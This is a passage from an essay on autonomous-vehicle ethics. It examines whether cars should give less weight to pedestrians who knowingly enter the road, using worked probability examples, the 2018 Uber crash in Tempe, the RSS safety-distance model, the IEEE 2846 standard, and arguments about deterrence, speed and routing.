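In the earlier example, where the car could only stay in its lane or swerve, it stayed if the weight on the people in the road was below two-thirds. Here that weight is 1 − 0.5*q*, so the car stays only if *q* is above two-thirds. At lower confidence, it swerves, as it would without a discount. If knowing entrants get a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, *q* has to exceed five-sixths, and at 0.7 the car swerves even if it is certain they entered knowingly. If the car can brake along the kerb, it does so whatever *q* is.

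A small child can't knowingly accept a risk, so *q* is 0 for her. Suppose one of the two people in the road is a child and the other is an adult who certainly entered knowingly, so his *q* is 1. Each has a 0.3 risk of death if the car stays in its lane. The adult's risk counts as 0.15 and the child's as 0.3. The total of 0.45 is more than the 0.4 risk to the person on the sidewalk, so the car swerves. The car also has to identify the child. If it estimates a 40 percent chance that a small figure is a child, *q* for that person can't be higher than 0.6.

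Even a rare signal fault can lower *q* substantially. Suppose the car has a green light and infers that pedestrians have a red one, but the pedestrian signal at this junction is jammed on green a thousandth of the time. Suppose also that 1 in 200 pedestrians steps out on red when a car is coming, while everyone steps out on green. Out of 200,000 pedestrians, about 200 arrive while the signal is jammed, and all of them step out. Of the other 199,800, about 999 step out on red. So about one in six of the people the car finds in the road had a green signal. If the car would otherwise have been 90 percent sure that they entered knowingly, *q* falls to 0.75.

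The effect can be much larger with two people in the road. If they are strangers who decided independently, the chance that both would step out on red is only 1 in 40,000. A jam is then about 40 times as likely, and *q* falls to about 0.02. This calculation doesn't apply to friends crossing together, because one tends to follow the other. But when several people are in the road at once, the signal is often faulty, and a discount could cause the most deaths in those cases.

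Averaging the two weights also treats both kinds of error as equally serious. Someone who thinks it is worse to take protection away from an innocent person than to leave it with a careless one should want no discount until *q* is very high, perhaps 0.95. Few of the people a car encounters in the road would meet that threshold.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. Fortune (2019), citing investigators' documents, reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a more complicated explanation.

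The car's software predicted where things would go partly by assigning them goals, such as following a lane. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. It could still predict that one of them would cross, but only from her movements while it continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. It then labelled her a bicycle, an unknown object, and a bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions. Until the last change, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

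At the last change, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software predicted that she would be directly in the car's path and detected the emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The car also wasn't designed to brake as hard as it could when this would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone and didn't look up until about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

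The car didn't have to endanger anybody else to save her. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at just under 45 miles per hour. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

Failing to expect a person is different from giving her less weight. If a car puts the probability of killing someone at zero, the expected harm to her is zero even if she has full weight. If the Uber car had predicted a 90 percent chance of killing Herzberg and given her a weight of 0.5, it would still have weighed 0.45 weighted expected deaths against a few seconds' delay, and it would have braked.

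But the two mistakes can have the same cause. Designers who think people shouldn't cross at a certain place may confuse this normative expectation with a predictive one, and build a car on the assumption that no one will cross there.

It is also unclear how aware Herzberg was of the danger when she entered the road. Signs on the central strip told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, 380 feet away. But the strip also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and the two signs on the side where she was crossing faced the road. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and made the signs double-sided. Investigators couldn't determine how she had reached the strip, so a car could hardly work out in a second what she knew.

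### What a car may assume about other people

Engineers have tried to settle in advance which assumptions a car may make. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas based on five rules:

- don't run into anyone from behind;
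- don't cut in recklessly;
- don't insist on the right of way if others don't give it;
- take care where visibility is poor;
- avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

When one car follows another at the same speed *v*, the minimum safe distance is

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*).

The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels during its response time *ρ* if it accelerates at the highest permitted rate *a*. The third is its braking distance at a rate *b* that it can guarantee. The last is the front car's braking distance at rate *B*, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect.

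Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, and the rear car responds in half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and can brake at 5 m/s². If the rear car may assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s², it can follow at 14.6 metres. If it has to allow for 10 m/s², the maximum in a German rule that IEEE (2022) cites, it needs 22.1 metres. It would need 33.4 metres to allow for the car in front stopping instantly, and traffic would hardly flow. Mobileye's researchers want regulators to set these values, because they determine what a driver, human or robotic, is allowed to assume about other road users.

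Like the principle of trust in German and Austrian law, RSS governs the precautions a car takes, not how much anyone's death counts. If another driver breaks the rules, the car must still avoid a collision when it can do so without endangering others, whatever that driver knew or intended. RSS also assumes the car's hardware works, so it doesn't cover a choice forced by failed brakes.

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that designers must consider. A presentation from January 2022 defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This expectation is predictive, because it depends on what people do rather than what they should do, so one of the scenarios includes pedestrians who cross against the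 signal.

For each scenario, designers have to assume limits on things like a pedestrian's speed and reaction time. The choice matters a great deal. One study that the working group reviewed found that jaywalkers moved at an average of 1.8 metres per second and a maximum of 4.6. A person standing three metres from the car's path would reach it in 1.7 seconds at the average speed and in 0.7 seconds at the maximum.

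According to a status report from IEEE (2026), the working group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and a May 2026 amendment to the standard covers additional scenarios and road users. But the scope statement in IEEE's *WG* excludes errors of perception and prediction. A designer who followed the standard would have had to consider people who cross on red, but the standard wouldn't have stopped the Uber car from mistaking Herzberg for a vehicle.

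### Deterrence and exploitation

The Munich researchers also defend their responsibility term because they think it could help deter pedestrians from running out in front of self-driving cars. They worry that pedestrians will do this because they know the cars will stop.

As the comparison with kidney transplants showed, a discount that applies only to forced choices would deter few people, because such choices are so rare. Suppose someone who crosses on red has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in front of a car that can't stop, and one in a thousand of those emergencies forces a choice. The discount then adds at most one in a billion to her risk of death. To deter her, cars would have to brake later or pass closer to her in ordinary traffic, which would treat her life as worth less than other people's time.

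The discount would also do little about exploitation. A man who steps in front of a robotaxi to make it stop is relying on its brakes, which nearly always work. Sudden stops can hurt people inside the car, and *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes injuries from hard braking. The car should still brake, but the risk to its occupants is a good reason to fine people who do this deliberately, since a court has time to hear their side.

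It is unclear from recent reports on robotaxis how pedestrians respond to them. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, although Waymo's data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. We can't tell from these findings whether the close calls involved pedestrians taking advantage of the cars, or whether the low crash rate reflects pedestrians becoming more careful. A better test would be to count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same junctions, before and after a service arrives.

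Even if a discount made pedestrians more careful, it might be unfair to ask this of them. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, quote the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng's advice to people around self-driving cars, "Please be lawful and please be considerate". They accept that everyone on the road has some responsibility for safety, but object to developers making pedestrians primarily responsible for their own. A discount would go further than Ng's advice, because a pedestrian who ignored the advice could lose some of her protection. As the circularity objection showed, a company can't justify reducing her protection just by announcing the discount.

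### Speed, distance and route

A car can also take people's entitlement to safety into account long before an emergency, when it chooses its speed, its distance from people and its route. For this it needs information about the kind of place it is in, which a map can usually provide, but not about what anyone there is thinking. Governments already do something similar when they set speed limits and rules about safe distances, which the Munich researchers point out implicitly weigh risk against the flow of traffic.

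Suppose a car drives 500 metres past a row of cafés at 30 km/h instead of 50. The journey takes 24 seconds longer, and if the brakes fail, the car has only 36 percent as much kinetic energy. The lower speed protects the guests on the terrace and anyone who has stepped into the road, careless or not, and nobody has to bear a greater risk for someone else's sake.

Small differences in speed can matter. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports a father's account that a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter, who had fallen in a crosswalk. Waymo claims that the car wouldn't have hit her. A car braking firmly, at 7 m/s², needs about 13 feet more to stop from 30 miles per hour than from 25.

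The choice of route can depend more directly on the distinction. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a shopping street or a freight depot, and either route would expose ten people to the same small risk. The depot's workers have been trained to watch for vehicles and have agreed to work around this robot, but the shoppers have done neither. The workers' training and agreement are a reason to choose the depot, and the operator can check the training records before the robot sets out.

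This approach can also move danger to the wrong places. Borenstein and colleagues warn that if a city lowers speed limits where cars and people often meet, vehicles may take other streets. An operator that avoided streets with cafés and sidewalks might send its cars through districts without them, where people walk along the edge of the road. The operator should therefore count everyone its cars are likely to meet, including people who cross where they aren't supposed to, and then take extra care where people are entitled to expect safety.

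Driving more slowly won't prevent every forced choice. A car whose brakes fail at 20 km/h may still have to choose whom to hit, but it is far less likely to kill that person, so misjudging them matters much less.
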